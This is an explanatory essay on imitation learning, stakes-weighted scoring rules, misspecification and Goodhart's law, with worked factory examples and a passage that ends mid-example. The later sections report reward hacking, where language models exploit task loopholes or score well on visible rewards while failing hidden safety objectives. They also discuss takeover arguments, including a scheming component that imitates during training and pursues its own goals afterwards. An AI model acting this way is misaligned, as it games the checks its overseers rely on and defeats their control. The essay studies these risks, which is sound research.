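# Stakes-weighted scoring rules and the case for pure imitation

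## What are scoring rules, imitation and misspecification?

Imitation learning trains a model to act as a person would, using a record of what that person did. Training requires a scoring rule, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's actual choices. The usual scoring rule is log loss, which developers also use to train large language models on text. Log loss gives every recorded choice equal weight, while a stakes-weighted scoring rule gives more weight to choices on which more depends.

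Suppose an operator watches over a machine in a factory. She almost always lets it run, but very occasionally, when a guard has slipped or somebody's hand is too close, she stops it. Her employer records her work, trains a model to predict what she will do next, and then replaces her with the model. A perfect copy would raise no difficulty, but if the copy is imperfect, it matters where the errors fall. A small error about the long quiet stretches matters much less than a small error about the moments when she would stop the machine. In this example, the operator is the demonstrator and the model is the imitator. The stakes of a situation are how much it matters, by the standard people actually care about, that the imitator acts well in it.

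### Scoring rules

Nobody can predict the operator with certainty, so the imitator outputs a probability for each thing she might do. A scoring rule takes that forecast, together with what then happened, and returns a loss. The idea comes from weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with first looking, in 1950, for a penalty that a dishonest forecaster could not play. The property he was after now has a name: a scoring rule is strictly proper if its expected loss is lowest only when the forecast equals the true distribution. (Some of the literature turns the sign round. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards to maximise, and the theory is otherwise the same.)

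Suppose the action is yes/no, such as whether the operator stops the machine. Let q be the probability that she stops it in a given situation, and p the probability the imitator assigns to her stopping it. Log loss is −log p if she stops it and −log(1 − p) if she does not. The Brier score is (1 − p)² if she stops it and p² if she does not.

Averaged over what she might do, log loss comes to

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

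Its slope in p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative while p is below q, zero at p = q and positive above it. There is one minimum, at the true probability. The Brier score needs no calculus, because its average rearranges:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not involve p, and the squared gap vanishes only at p = q.

Some rules that look just as sensible are useless for copying a rare action. One sets the imitator's loss to one minus the probability it gave to whatever happened. The average loss is then q + p(1 − 2q), a straight line in p. For any action the operator takes less than half the time, this is lowest at p = 0, so training on this rule would produce an imitator that never stops the machine. Gneiting and Raftery describe this linear score as improper despite its intuitive appeal. They also discuss the zero-one score, which checks only whether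 the outcome the forecast made likeliest happened. It is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 40% and 0.01% for stopping get the same score when both make "keep running" the likelier outcome.

When there are more than two possible actions, it matters that log loss depends only on the probability the imitator gave to the action that occurred. Waghmare and Ziegel show that log loss is essentially the only smooth proper rule with this feature. Suppose the operator eases the speed down by one notch, and the imitator had put 60% on that. The loss is −log 0.6 whether the remaining 40% was on easing down by two notches or on going to full speed. Gneiting and Raftery report that atmospheric scientists have objected to this and proposed rules that give credit for near misses. Such rules work well for temperatures, which come with a scale, but for actions someone first has to decide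 which mistakes count as near.

### Unpredictability, misfit and frequency

The expected loss of a proper rule always splits into two parts. For log loss and a yes/no action they are

−q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

and

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The upper expression is the Shannon entropy of the operator's choice. It measures how unpredictable her choice is, and even a perfect copy of her would incur this loss. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a particle-physics study, calls it the irreducible loss. The lower expression is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from demonstrator to imitator. This is the misfit, the expected log loss above the minimum, and it is zero exactly when p = q.

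A recording covers many situations. Call everything that the model receives as input at a given moment the context, x, and write f(x) for how often that context occurs in the recordings. The expected log loss over the whole of the operator's work is then

Σ f(x) × [unpredictability in x + misfit in x],

with the sum running over contexts. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, write the objective in this form, as an average over the states that the expert visits, and observe that the entropy part is a constant that the imitator cannot affect. Training therefore comes down to making the sum of f(x) × misfit as small as possible.

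That product depends on how often a context arises and how far off the imitator's probabilities are when it does, but not on the consequences. Two contexts with the same frequency and the same misfit add the same amount to the total, even if the machine is idling in one and about to cut off someone's finger in the other. Switching to the Brier score changes the measure of misfit to (p − q)², which also ignores consequences. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) breaks down a language model's overall loss in the same way, as an average of per-word losses, each weighted by how many times the word occurs in the training data.

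Log loss does penalize errors on rare actions. If the imitator assigns a stop a probability p close to zero and the operator then stops the machine, the loss, −log p, is very large, and it has no upper limit. But the size of the penalty depends only on p. If the operator also taps the pressure gauge about as rarely as she stops the machine, and the tapping has no effect, log loss penalizes underestimating the chance of a tap just as heavily as underestimating the chance of a stop.

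The frequencies f(x) don't affect where training ends up if the imitator can match its target perfectly. Waghmare and Ziegel give the general result for forecasts that depend on a context. Under a strictly proper rule, the average loss is lowest only if the forecast matches the true distribution in every context that has a chance of occurring. An imitator that can reach that point has no error to distribute across contexts.

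### Imitation from demonstrations

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define imitation learning as learning from recordings of a demonstrator's situations and actions, without a reward signal. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which treats the problem as ordinary prediction, with the situation as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct answer. The version they study picks the model with the smallest total log loss over every step of every recording. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of that field, cites autonomous driving as an early application.

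Pure imitation is behaviour cloning with unweighted log loss and no reward or stakes supplied by anyone. It is attractive in practice because people can often show what they want far more easily than they can define it. Foster and colleagues mention robotic grasping as an example. Pure imitation is also less obviously vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy, once optimised, to stop tracking what is wanted.

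Next-token prediction, the basic training task of a language model, is a case of behaviour cloning, as *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains. A token is a word or a fragment of one. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and adding that token to the text produces the next situation. The demonstrator is whoever wrote the text, which for a large model means a very large number of people. The same split of the loss applies here. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) proves that the next-token loss equals the KL divergence from data to model plus the entropy of the data.

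However, f(x) counts the situations that the demonstrator got into, while an imitator running the machine gets into situations of its own making. *Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model with low error on the demonstrator's situations can still have large error on the ones it meets when it acts. For example, an operator who always stops the machine in time leaves no recordings of a badly jammed one, so f(x) is zero for that context and the loss doesn't depend on what the imitator does there.

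### Misspecification

Much of the theory of imitation assumes realizability, meaning that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the demonstrator exactly. Under misspecification, no setting does. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, consider realizability an impractical assumption, and the examples in the literature support their view.

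The model may be too small. Rohatgi and colleagues mention language models of limited capacity that have to represent all the text on the internet, and weak student models that learn from a stronger teacher. The demonstrator may also have information that the model lacks. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe human drivers who read hand gestures at a junction, which an autonomous car may be unable to recognise. They also mention physical differences, since a humanoid robot cannot make every movement a person can. Finally, the model may have the wrong functional form. If its log-odds of stopping a machine are linear in temperature, it cannot copy an operator who stops the machine when it is either too hot or too cold, however many other parameters it has. Rohatgi and colleagues give the case of a demonstrator who acts on the whole history while the model can use only the present state.

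When the model lacks information that the operator has, the split between unpredictability and misfit depends on what counts as the context. Suppose the operator can hear a bearing grind, but the model receives only temperature readings. If the context includes everything she hears, the imitator has a misfit that it can never eliminate. If the context is only the temperature, the imitator is compared with what she does on average at each temperature. It may then have no misfit, and her reactions to the noise count as unpredictability. The total loss is the same either way. So a misfit near zero, calculated from the model's own inputs, is no evidence that the imitator will do what she would do when the bearing fails.

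Too little data is a different problem with similar symptoms. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues separate three errors: imperfect search for the best parameters, a limited number of demonstrations, and misspecification. Better algorithms and more computation help with the search but cannot remove misspecification within a given class of models (a larger model or an extra sensor can, by changing the class). Rohatgi and colleagues put the difference into a bound of the form

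error ≤ C × (smallest error of any model in the class) + statistical error,

where error is the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, and the statistical part shrinks to nothing as demonstrations accumulate. Under realizability the middle term is zero, and by an earlier result of Foster and colleagues the guarantee for log loss improves in proportion to the data: twice the recordings, half the bound. Under misspecification the middle term stays however long the recording runs. If the recordings contain only four stops, the employer can keep recording. If the model has no microphone, more shifts will not help. In practice the two are easy to confuse, since a rare action is short of data almost by definition.

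Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for log loss, the multiplier C can grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence, so training can return a model much worse, by this measure, than the best one in the class. They prove a similar limit for any objective that adds up losses token by token, which appears to include a reweighted log loss.

Which member is "best in the class" depends on how misfit is measured. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) measures misspecification by the chance that a policy departs from the expert at any point in a run, so every departure counts the same. Strictly proper rules agree on which forecast is perfect, but Waghmare and Ziegel stress that these rules rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1%, and two forecasts put it at 0.1% and 3%. The Brier misfits are 0.000081 and 0.0004, which makes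 0.1% the better forecast, while the log-loss misfits are about 0.0141 and 0.0092 (with natural logarithms), which makes 3% better.

Under misspecification, the scoring rule and the frequencies in the data together determine which flawed imitator training produces. In pure imitation, nobody makes that choice with the stakes in mind. The frequencies reflect how the factory happened to run, and the logarithmic score doesn't account for whether an error could injure someone's fingers. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that recordings alone cannot show what is at stake, because a learner has to interact with its environment to find out which of its mistakes are serious. A person could instead specify the stakes, but might get them wrong. If some error is unavoidable, it remains an open question who should decide where it falls.

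## Why might imitation avoid Goodhart's law?

The main alternative to copying a person is reinforcement learning, which scores what a model does and trains it to score highly. The score is called the reward. Instead of recording the operator, her employer could reward a model for each unit the machine produces and deduct some reward for each recorded injury. But the employer wants a productive factory where nobody gets hurt, and an unrecorded injury doesn't lower the reward. The reward is a proxy, and Goodhart's law predicts that training hard on it will eventually stop producing what the employer wants.

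### How optimising a proxy goes wrong

An action can score highly because it is good or because the reward overestimates it. Searching for the highest score selects for both kinds of action, and a harder search is more likely to find the badly overestimated ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a language model has three possible answers to a question.

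| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% an irrelevant score on which C does very well. As a result, C gets the highest reward even though it is the worst answer. Anyone who checked the reward only on typical answers would miss this, because it correctly ranks A above B.

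The simplest way to optimise a reward is best-of-n sampling: draw n answers and keep the one with the highest reward. With these numbers, a single draw has an average acceptability of 0.743. Keeping the best of four raises this to 0.844, because B rarely has the highest reward. Keeping the best of twenty gives 0.734, slightly worse than no optimisation, and keeping the best of a hundred gives 0.466. Most batches of a hundred include C, which has the highest reward whenever it appears.

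Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in language models. Developers often get their reward from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Human comparisons are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and validate proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

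For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward closely followed the formula

gold reward = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, and α and β depend on the proxy. The formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. In other words, at four times the KL divergence that gave the best result, the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A larger language model did not over-optimise noticeably more than a smaller one.

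Random error in the reward is not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then the expected true reward rises with the proxy reward, but more slowly. When the true reward and the noise have equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise had some other distribution or something else caused the fall. In the three-answer example, the true reward falls because the error is largest on an answer that is rare and bad.

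Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the effect outside language models. They generated small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, decision trees and random networks of states. For each environment, they drew a true reward at random and mixed it with another random reward in varying proportions to make ten proxies that differed in their closeness to the true reward. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. Of 30,400 data points, 19.3% showed a Goodhart drop, where the true reward first rose and then fell. That percentage depends on how they chose the rewards and counts small drops as well as large ones, so it is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail. The experiments do show that the effect can occur without a neural network or human feedback.

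Their explanation is geometric. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, can be described by how often it leads to each action in each state. The possible policies then fill a solid with flat faces, and every reward has a direction in which it increases fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction increases both at first. Eventually the path reaches a face and has to turn along it. The new direction still increases the proxy but may reduce the true reward.

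This suggests stopping early, and Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that prevented every drop in true reward in their experiments. However, the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, so the designer has to know how wrong the proxy might be.

More recent work puts numbers on how much optimisation a proxy can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the language-model experiment with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The achievable gain grew roughly as

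√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. The logarithm arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of many random draws beats the average by an amount that grows very slowly with the number of draws. Under this law, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power. The exact form is less certain than the slowness. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and plain log M explained 99.0%. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted existing answers and did not retrain a model, and their labels came from a reward model and not from people.

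Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions a very capable agent optimising a fixed proxy defined on outcomes tends to cause catastrophe. To make the proxy safe, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people value. Random behaviour does no great harm in their model, because reaching the extreme outcomes that the proxy overrates takes skill. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable. They treat training on human actions separately, because it judges the actions themselves rather than their outcomes.

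### What changes when the target is a person

Pure imitation trains a model to match the distribution of the operator's actions. The operator has already taken these actions, and their consequences have already occurred in the factory. A reward can be highest for an action that nobody has ever taken, and training will then push the model towards it. Log loss pushes the imitator away from such an action, because assigning probability to it leaves less for the actions in the recordings.

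There is also no score to inflate beyond a perfect copy, which already has the minimum expected log loss. Suppose that the three answers in the table come from a human demonstrator, who gives C 2% of the time. An imitator that gives C 90% of the time, and splits the rest evenly between A and B, has a misfit of about 2.16. The irrelevant feature that made C attractive to the reward does nothing to reduce this loss. (A model can push its loss on a particular recording below the minimum by memorising the recording. But memorising does not help on new shifts, so the employer can detect it by keeping some shifts out of the training data.)

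Finally, no designer has to state any values. The operator stops the machine when somebody's hand is too close, and the imitator learns to do the same without anyone assigning a numerical value to preventing the injury. Somebody still has to choose the demonstrator, though, and the imitator will learn to be careless if the demonstrator is.

Pure imitation seems to get this protection from having existing behaviour as its target. Removing the reward model is not enough. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that they also over-optimise, and that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning describes them well. These algorithms still push the model towards whatever seems preferable, which can be something no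 person would write.

But imitation also limits performance. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that even a perfect imitator can only do as well as its source, apart from being faster and more consistent. A developer who wants a model to find a cure that no doctor knows has no demonstrations for it to copy. Marklund and colleagues accept that rewarding outcomes is both what makes superhuman achievements possible and the source of the danger.

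Frontier models are not pure imitators. As of 2026, developers first train them to predict human text and then typically apply reinforcement learning, using human preferences or automatically checkable results, as *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes for models that use tools. Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. The model later trained by reinforcement learning exploited loopholes in its tasks 13.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the model whose later training relied mainly on examples. This fits the argument for imitation, but the models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning caused the whole gap. More reinforcement learning may not fix such failures. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that it did not correct frontier models that scored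 well on the reward they could observe while doing worse on hidden safety objectives.

Some of these methods keep an element of imitation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how developers who train on human preferences subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from a reference model, measured by KL divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the model closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

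### A guarantee for every measure of quality

The claim that nobody has to state any values has a precise version. Call a complete record of a run, with every situation and every action, a trajectory. Let P(t) be the probability that the demonstrator produces trajectory t, and Q(t) the probability that the imitator does when it runs the machine itself. The Hellinger distance between them is

D = √( Σ (√P(t) − √Q(t))² ),

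with the sum running over all possible trajectories. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and √2 if they have no trajectory in common. Now take any measure of quality that gives each trajectory a value between 0 and 1. Rohatgi and colleagues state that

imitator's expected quality ≥ demonstrator's expected quality − D.

The proof is short. The gap in expected quality is largest if the measure gives 1 to every trajectory that the demonstrator produces more often and 0 to every other trajectory. The gap is then half the sum of |P(t) − Q(t)|. Each of these terms equals |√P(t) − √Q(t)| × (√P(t) + √Q(t)), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds half their sum by

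½ × D × √( Σ (√P(t) + √Q(t))² ).

The last square root is at most 2, so the gap is at most D.

The definition of D does not include the measure of quality, so the guarantee holds for every such measure, and nobody has to specify one. If D is 0.01, the imitator is at most 0.01 worse than the operator by the employer's standard, her colleagues' standard, or any standard that nobody has thought of yet. A proxy reward has no comparable guarantee, because how well it works depends on how it relates to the particular standard people care about.

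Training on log loss can make D small, because the square of D is never more than the KL divergence between the two distributions over trajectories. That divergence is the total misfit over one of the demonstrator's runs, so a total misfit of 0.0001 guarantees that D is at most 0.01. This partly resolves the worry about situations that never come up in the demonstrator's work, since the imitator can only get into them by first doing something the demonstrator would not do, which already counts as misfit. But the misfit has to be small in total, and over a shift with 10,000 decisions, a total of 0.0001 allows an average of only 0.00000001 per decision.

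The guarantee depends on quality being between 0 and 1. If quality ranges from 0 to 1,000, the permitted shortfall is 1,000 times larger, so a distance of 0.01 allows a loss of 10. Suppose an ordinary shift is worth one unit more than leaving the machine off, and a severe injury reduces quality by 1,000 units. A loss of 10 then cancels the value of ten ordinary shifts. Rescaling quality to fit between 0 and 1 doesn't help, because an ordinary shift is then worth only 0.001, and a loss of 0.01 still cancels ten of them. The imitator can be trained without anyone stating the stakes, but nobody can tell whether a distance of 0.01 is small enough without knowing their range.

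The figure of 10 is a worst case, and the loss is smaller when the demonstrator is careful. If she never produces a certain kind of trajectory, the imitator produces it with a probability of at most D², which is 0.0001 here. Suppose the guard slips on one shift in 10,000, the operator always stops the machine when it does, and the imitator never stops it. The distance is then about 0.014, which would allow a loss of about 14. But if each missed stop causes a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is only 0.1 per shift. Losing the full 10 at a distance of 0.01 requires a more unusual case, such as a demonstrator who chooses with equal probability between two actions, one of which loses 1,000 more than the other, and an imitator that picks the worse one 51% of the time.

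The range also determines how much data the employer needs. Foster and colleagues prove bounds on lost reward for log loss, and these bounds grow in proportion to the range of total reward. If the demonstrator's actions are always predictable from the situation, the bound shrinks in proportion to the number of recordings, so a range 100 times wider requires 100 times as many recordings. For demonstrators in general, the Hellinger bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of recordings, so the same widening requires 10,000 times as many. Both bounds assume that the model can copy the demonstrator exactly, and Paul Christiano argued in "Against mimicry" that most realistic systems can't.

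### Could an imitator still be dangerous?

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025, *AI Magazine*) applies similar reasoning to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor copy of any person and easy to distinguish from one, whereas an advanced imitator is likely to be a good copy. Cohen and Hutter conclude that predicting such an outcome requires a very careful argument, and they reply to six existing arguments.

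David Krueger made one of these arguments in 2019. People plan, so a good imitator of people has to learn something about planning. But "achieve this goal as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a person would". A person who plans a week ahead and gives up when tired is harder to describe than a planner without those limits. If training favours simple rules, the imitator might learn the unlimited version. The best way to guarantee almost any goal may include taking control of everything that could interfere with it.

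Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator has to account for all of its training data, in which people do not plan like this. Even the most thorough human effort looks nothing like taking over the world to guarantee a result. A model that predicted human behaviour in most situations and perfect planning in a few special ones would be more complicated. They expect an advanced learner to find a better explanation of the data if it is only a small change away.

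This is a strong reply for an imitator that has finished learning, in situations like those in its data. It is weaker for one that is still learning, because a network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits people place on planning, and somebody might deploy it too early. It is also weaker in situations where no human behaviour is on record, because there is then no data to distinguish a limited planner from an unlimited one.

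Most of the other arguments concern a part of the model that has its own goals. In one, this part imitates people faithfully throughout training and pursues its own goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training this part would be useful only for approving the output of whatever part does the imitating. A constant could do that equally well, so they expect training to gradually remove the scheming part.

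Imitation also may not keep a model's abilities at a human level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a language model learns from almost all written text and can use tools, search much faster than people and exchange information among millions of copies. This matters for the premise that no human has ever taken control of humanity, since one reason may be that none was able to. Each copy might act just as a person would in its place, but there are no recordings of a million people working together at that speed for the model to imitate.

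Even if Cohen and Hutter are right, we can infer little from their conclusion about whether the imitator will stop the machine. Taking control of humanity would require a long series of actions unlike anything in the recordings, which a good imitator is very unlikely to produce by accident. But letting the machine run when a guard has slipped requires only one wrong probability, in a situation that hardly affects the average loss. The imitator that never stops the machine is no threat to humanity, but it is very hard to tell apart from the operator. If the guard slips on one shift in 10,000, an observer would have to watch 10,000 shifts on average before seeing the two act differently.

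## What does log loss sacrifice when the imitator cannot match the demonstrator?

An imitator that can't match the demonstrator everywhere will tend to be wrong where its errors add least to the average loss. Suppose 99% of situations are routine, and the operator stops the machine in 5% of them. The other 1% are critical because somebody's hand is close to the blade, and she stops the machine in 95% of those. The imitator receives a sensor reading that distinguishes the two, but its functional form is too simple to use the reading, so it can only learn a single stopping rate, p, for all situations.

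### One stopping rate for every situation

An employer who wants to protect the critical situations can multiply the loss in them by a weight, w. Pure imitation is the case w = 1. The slope of the expected log loss in p is

[0.99(p − 0.05) + 0.01w(p − 0.95)] / (p(1 − p)),

which is zero at

p = (0.0495 + 0.0095w) / (0.99 + 0.01w).

Over 10,000 situations, three choices of weight give these results:

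| | Stopping rate | Stops in 9,900 routine situations | Stops in 100 critical situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 5% or 95% | 495 | 95 |
| Imitator, no weighting | 5.9% | 584 | 6 |
| Imitator, weight of 99 | 50% | 4,950 | 50 |
| Imitator, weight of 1,000 | 87% | 8,602 | 87 |

Without weighting, the imitator is nearly right in routine situations but lets the machine run in 94 of the 100 critical ones. This barely affects the average loss. The misfit is 2.49 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) in a critical situation and 0.0008 in a routine one, which averages to 0.026. A perfect copy would have an average loss of 0.199, because the operator is somewhat unpredictable, and this imitator has an average loss of 0.224. Counting stops would not reveal the problem either. The operator and the imitator each stop the machine 590 times in 10,000 situations, because the imitator's 89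 extra stops in routine situations offset the 89 it misses in critical ones.

Weighting reduces critical errors but adds routine ones. When the weighted loss is at its minimum, the number of extra routine stops equals the weight, w, times the number of missing critical stops. With a weight of 99, the imitator makes 45 fewer critical stops than the operator and 4,455 more routine stops (99 × 45). With a weight of 1,000, it makes about 8 fewer critical stops and 8,100 more routine ones, so the factory would hardly run. The average unweighted misfit rises to 1.72 nats, 67 times the figure for pure imitation.

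A weight of 1,000 also has a different effect from a penalty of 1,000 for each missed stop. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a needless stop and 1,000 for a missed critical stop. The expected penalty then falls steadily as p rises, so it is lowest at a single rate of 100%. Weighted log loss leads to 87% because it still measures resemblance to the operator, who usually lets the machine run.

No weight can make the imitator accurate in both kinds of situation, because it must give the same probability in both. A model that could use the sensor reading would learn 5% and 95% at any of these weights. If the imitator never received the reading, 5.9% would be the operator's true stopping rate given the imitator's inputs, and weighting the critical recordings would train it toward a different rate.

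### When the choice of scoring rule matters

Replacing log loss with the Brier score would not change the imitator's best rate in this example. For any smooth, strictly proper rule, the slope of the expected loss is (p − q) times a positive factor that depends only on p. The factor is 1/(p(1 − p)) for log loss and 2 for the Brier score. When the imitator has a single rate, the factor is the same in every context, so it doesn't affect where the slope is zero. It matters once a model can make different errors in different contexts.

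Suppose that two contexts are equally common, and the operator stops the machine 50% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other. Training can produce only two models, each with one error:

| | Error | Brier misfit in that context | Log-loss misfit in that context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 65% instead of 50% | 0.0225 | 0.047 nats |
| Model B | 1% instead of 10% | 0.0081 | 0.144 nats |

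Model B has the lower Brier score and model A has the lower log loss.

Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015), in *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, explain such disagreements in terms of the people who act on a forecast. Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability of a storm. A fisherman might stay in port if it is above 25%, because he could lose his boat or his life in a storm. Storms keep tourists indoors, so a restaurant owner might cut staff, but only if the probability is above 75%. In general, acting above a threshold c is best for somebody who assigns a loss of c to a false alarm and 1 − c to a miss.

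Every proper rule for a yes/no outcome is a weighted average of the losses of such people, by a theorem that Elliott and colleagues take from earlier work. The weight on people with threshold c, called the rule's threshold weight, is the factor in the slope, evaluated at c.

Model A's error affects only decisions with thresholds between 50% and 65%, and model B's only those between 1% and 10%. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, but log loss gives a threshold of 5% about five times the weight of one at 57.5%, so it penalises model B more than model A. A threshold of 5% is right for someone who considers a missed stop 19 times as bad as a needless one.

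Log loss therefore favours people who worry about missing rare events. But it gives a threshold of 95% the same weight as one of 5%, which suits people with the opposite worry. Elliott and colleagues see no obvious reason for this symmetry when one kind of error is much more harmful, as when a country decides whether to admit imports that could carry an invasive species. Threshold weights also depend only on probabilities, so they are the same for stopping the machine as for tapping the pressure gauge.

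Elliott and colleagues also study rules without the symmetry. One weights each threshold c by 1/c, which emphasises low thresholds, and another by 1/(1 − c), which emphasises high ones. Adding the two rules gives log loss, since 1/c + 1/(1 − c) = 1/(c(1 − c)). In special cases, such rules lead to the same forecasts as log loss even under misspecification.

Elliott and colleagues prove this for mixtures of log loss and the low-threshold rule, using a model with one predictor, x, and one parameter. They assume that x is distributed symmetrically around zero, and that the true probability and the model's probability at x each equal one minus their value at −x. The rules then agree if the model's overestimates and underestimates, suitably weighted, balance on each side of zero. The model with the lowest log loss meets this condition because minimizing log loss balances the errors over the whole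 range, and the symmetry makes the two sides contribute equally.

The symmetry is a strong assumption because it implies that the event happens half the time on average, so it can't hold for an action as rare as stopping the machine.

To see what happens without it, Elliott and colleagues simulated four cases, each with a million observations. In each case they fitted a model whose log-odds were a single slope times x, while the true log-odds followed a curve. The first case had all the symmetries. The second had asymmetric true probabilities, and the third had values of x between −1 and 4. In the fourth, x ran from 0 to 10 and the true log-odds were the square root of x. The fitted slopes were:

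| Case | Log loss | Brier score | Low-threshold rule | High-threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Asymmetric probabilities | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.33 | −0.64 |
| Off-centre predictor | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Square root | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.41 |

In the second case, log loss and the Brier score still agree, and only the asymmetric rules differ. In the third and fourth cases, log loss and the Brier score disagree as well.

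In the square-root case, log loss sacrifices accuracy at x = 2 to reduce overconfidence at x = 9, because it penalises unjustified near-certainty heavily. At x = 2 the true probability is 80%, and the fitted slopes give 70% for log loss and 76% for the Brier score. At x = 9 the true probability is 95%, and the fitted slopes give 98% for log loss and 99.4% for the Brier score. Someone with a decision threshold of 75% would make the right decision at x = 2 with the Brier model and the wrong one with the log-loss model.

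How often the choice of scoring rule changes the decision depends on the threshold. In the second case, replacing log loss with an asymmetric rule changed the decision 5% of the time at a threshold of 60% and 12% of the time at 70%. In the third and fourth cases, even switching to another symmetric rule changed up to 15% and 17.5% of decisions, respectively, at the higher thresholds.

This suggests training on the rule that reflects the costs, but log loss has an advantage when data are limited. Elliott and colleagues repeated the simulations with 120 observations per fit, comparing log loss with training on the same rule that was later used to score the forecasts. The matching rule did better in most runs in 13 of 20 comparisons. When the low-threshold rule was used for scoring, training on it beat log loss in 80% of runs in the off-centre case but only 50% in the square-root case. Its estimates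 in the square-root case were also much noisier, with the middle 80% spanning 1.10, compared with 0.23 for log loss. Such noise is a serious concern for critical situations, where recordings are scarce.

### Errors over a long sequence of decisions

The examples so far treat each decision separately, but an operator makes many decisions in a shift, and a language model produces many tokens in an answer. If some model in the class matches the demonstrator exactly, the length of the sequence doesn't have to matter. Rohatgi and colleagues state the earlier result of Foster and colleagues as

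D² ≤ 2 log(N/δ) / n,

where D is again the Hellinger distance between demonstrator and imitator, N is the number of candidate models, n is the number of recordings and δ is the probability that the bound fails. With a million candidates, 10,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, D² is at most about 0.0034. This holds whether each recording contains ten decisions or ten thousand. The reason is that the probability of a trajectory is a product over its steps, so adding up the log losses of the steps gives the log loss of the trajectory as a whole.

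Under misspecification, this protection disappears. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example in which log loss selects a much worse copy than the best one available. A version of it for the factory has shifts with 100 decisions each. On one shift in 10,000, the guard is broken, and the operator stops the machine all 100 times that somebody reaches in. On every other shift, she lets it run throughout. Of those other shifts, 69 in 10,000 begin with a cold machine. Training can produce only two models:

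- The hesitant model copies her perfectly except on the broken-guard shift, where it stops the machine with a probability of 50% each time.
- The jumpy model copies her perfectly except on cold starts, where it makes a needless stop at the first decision with a probability of 20%.

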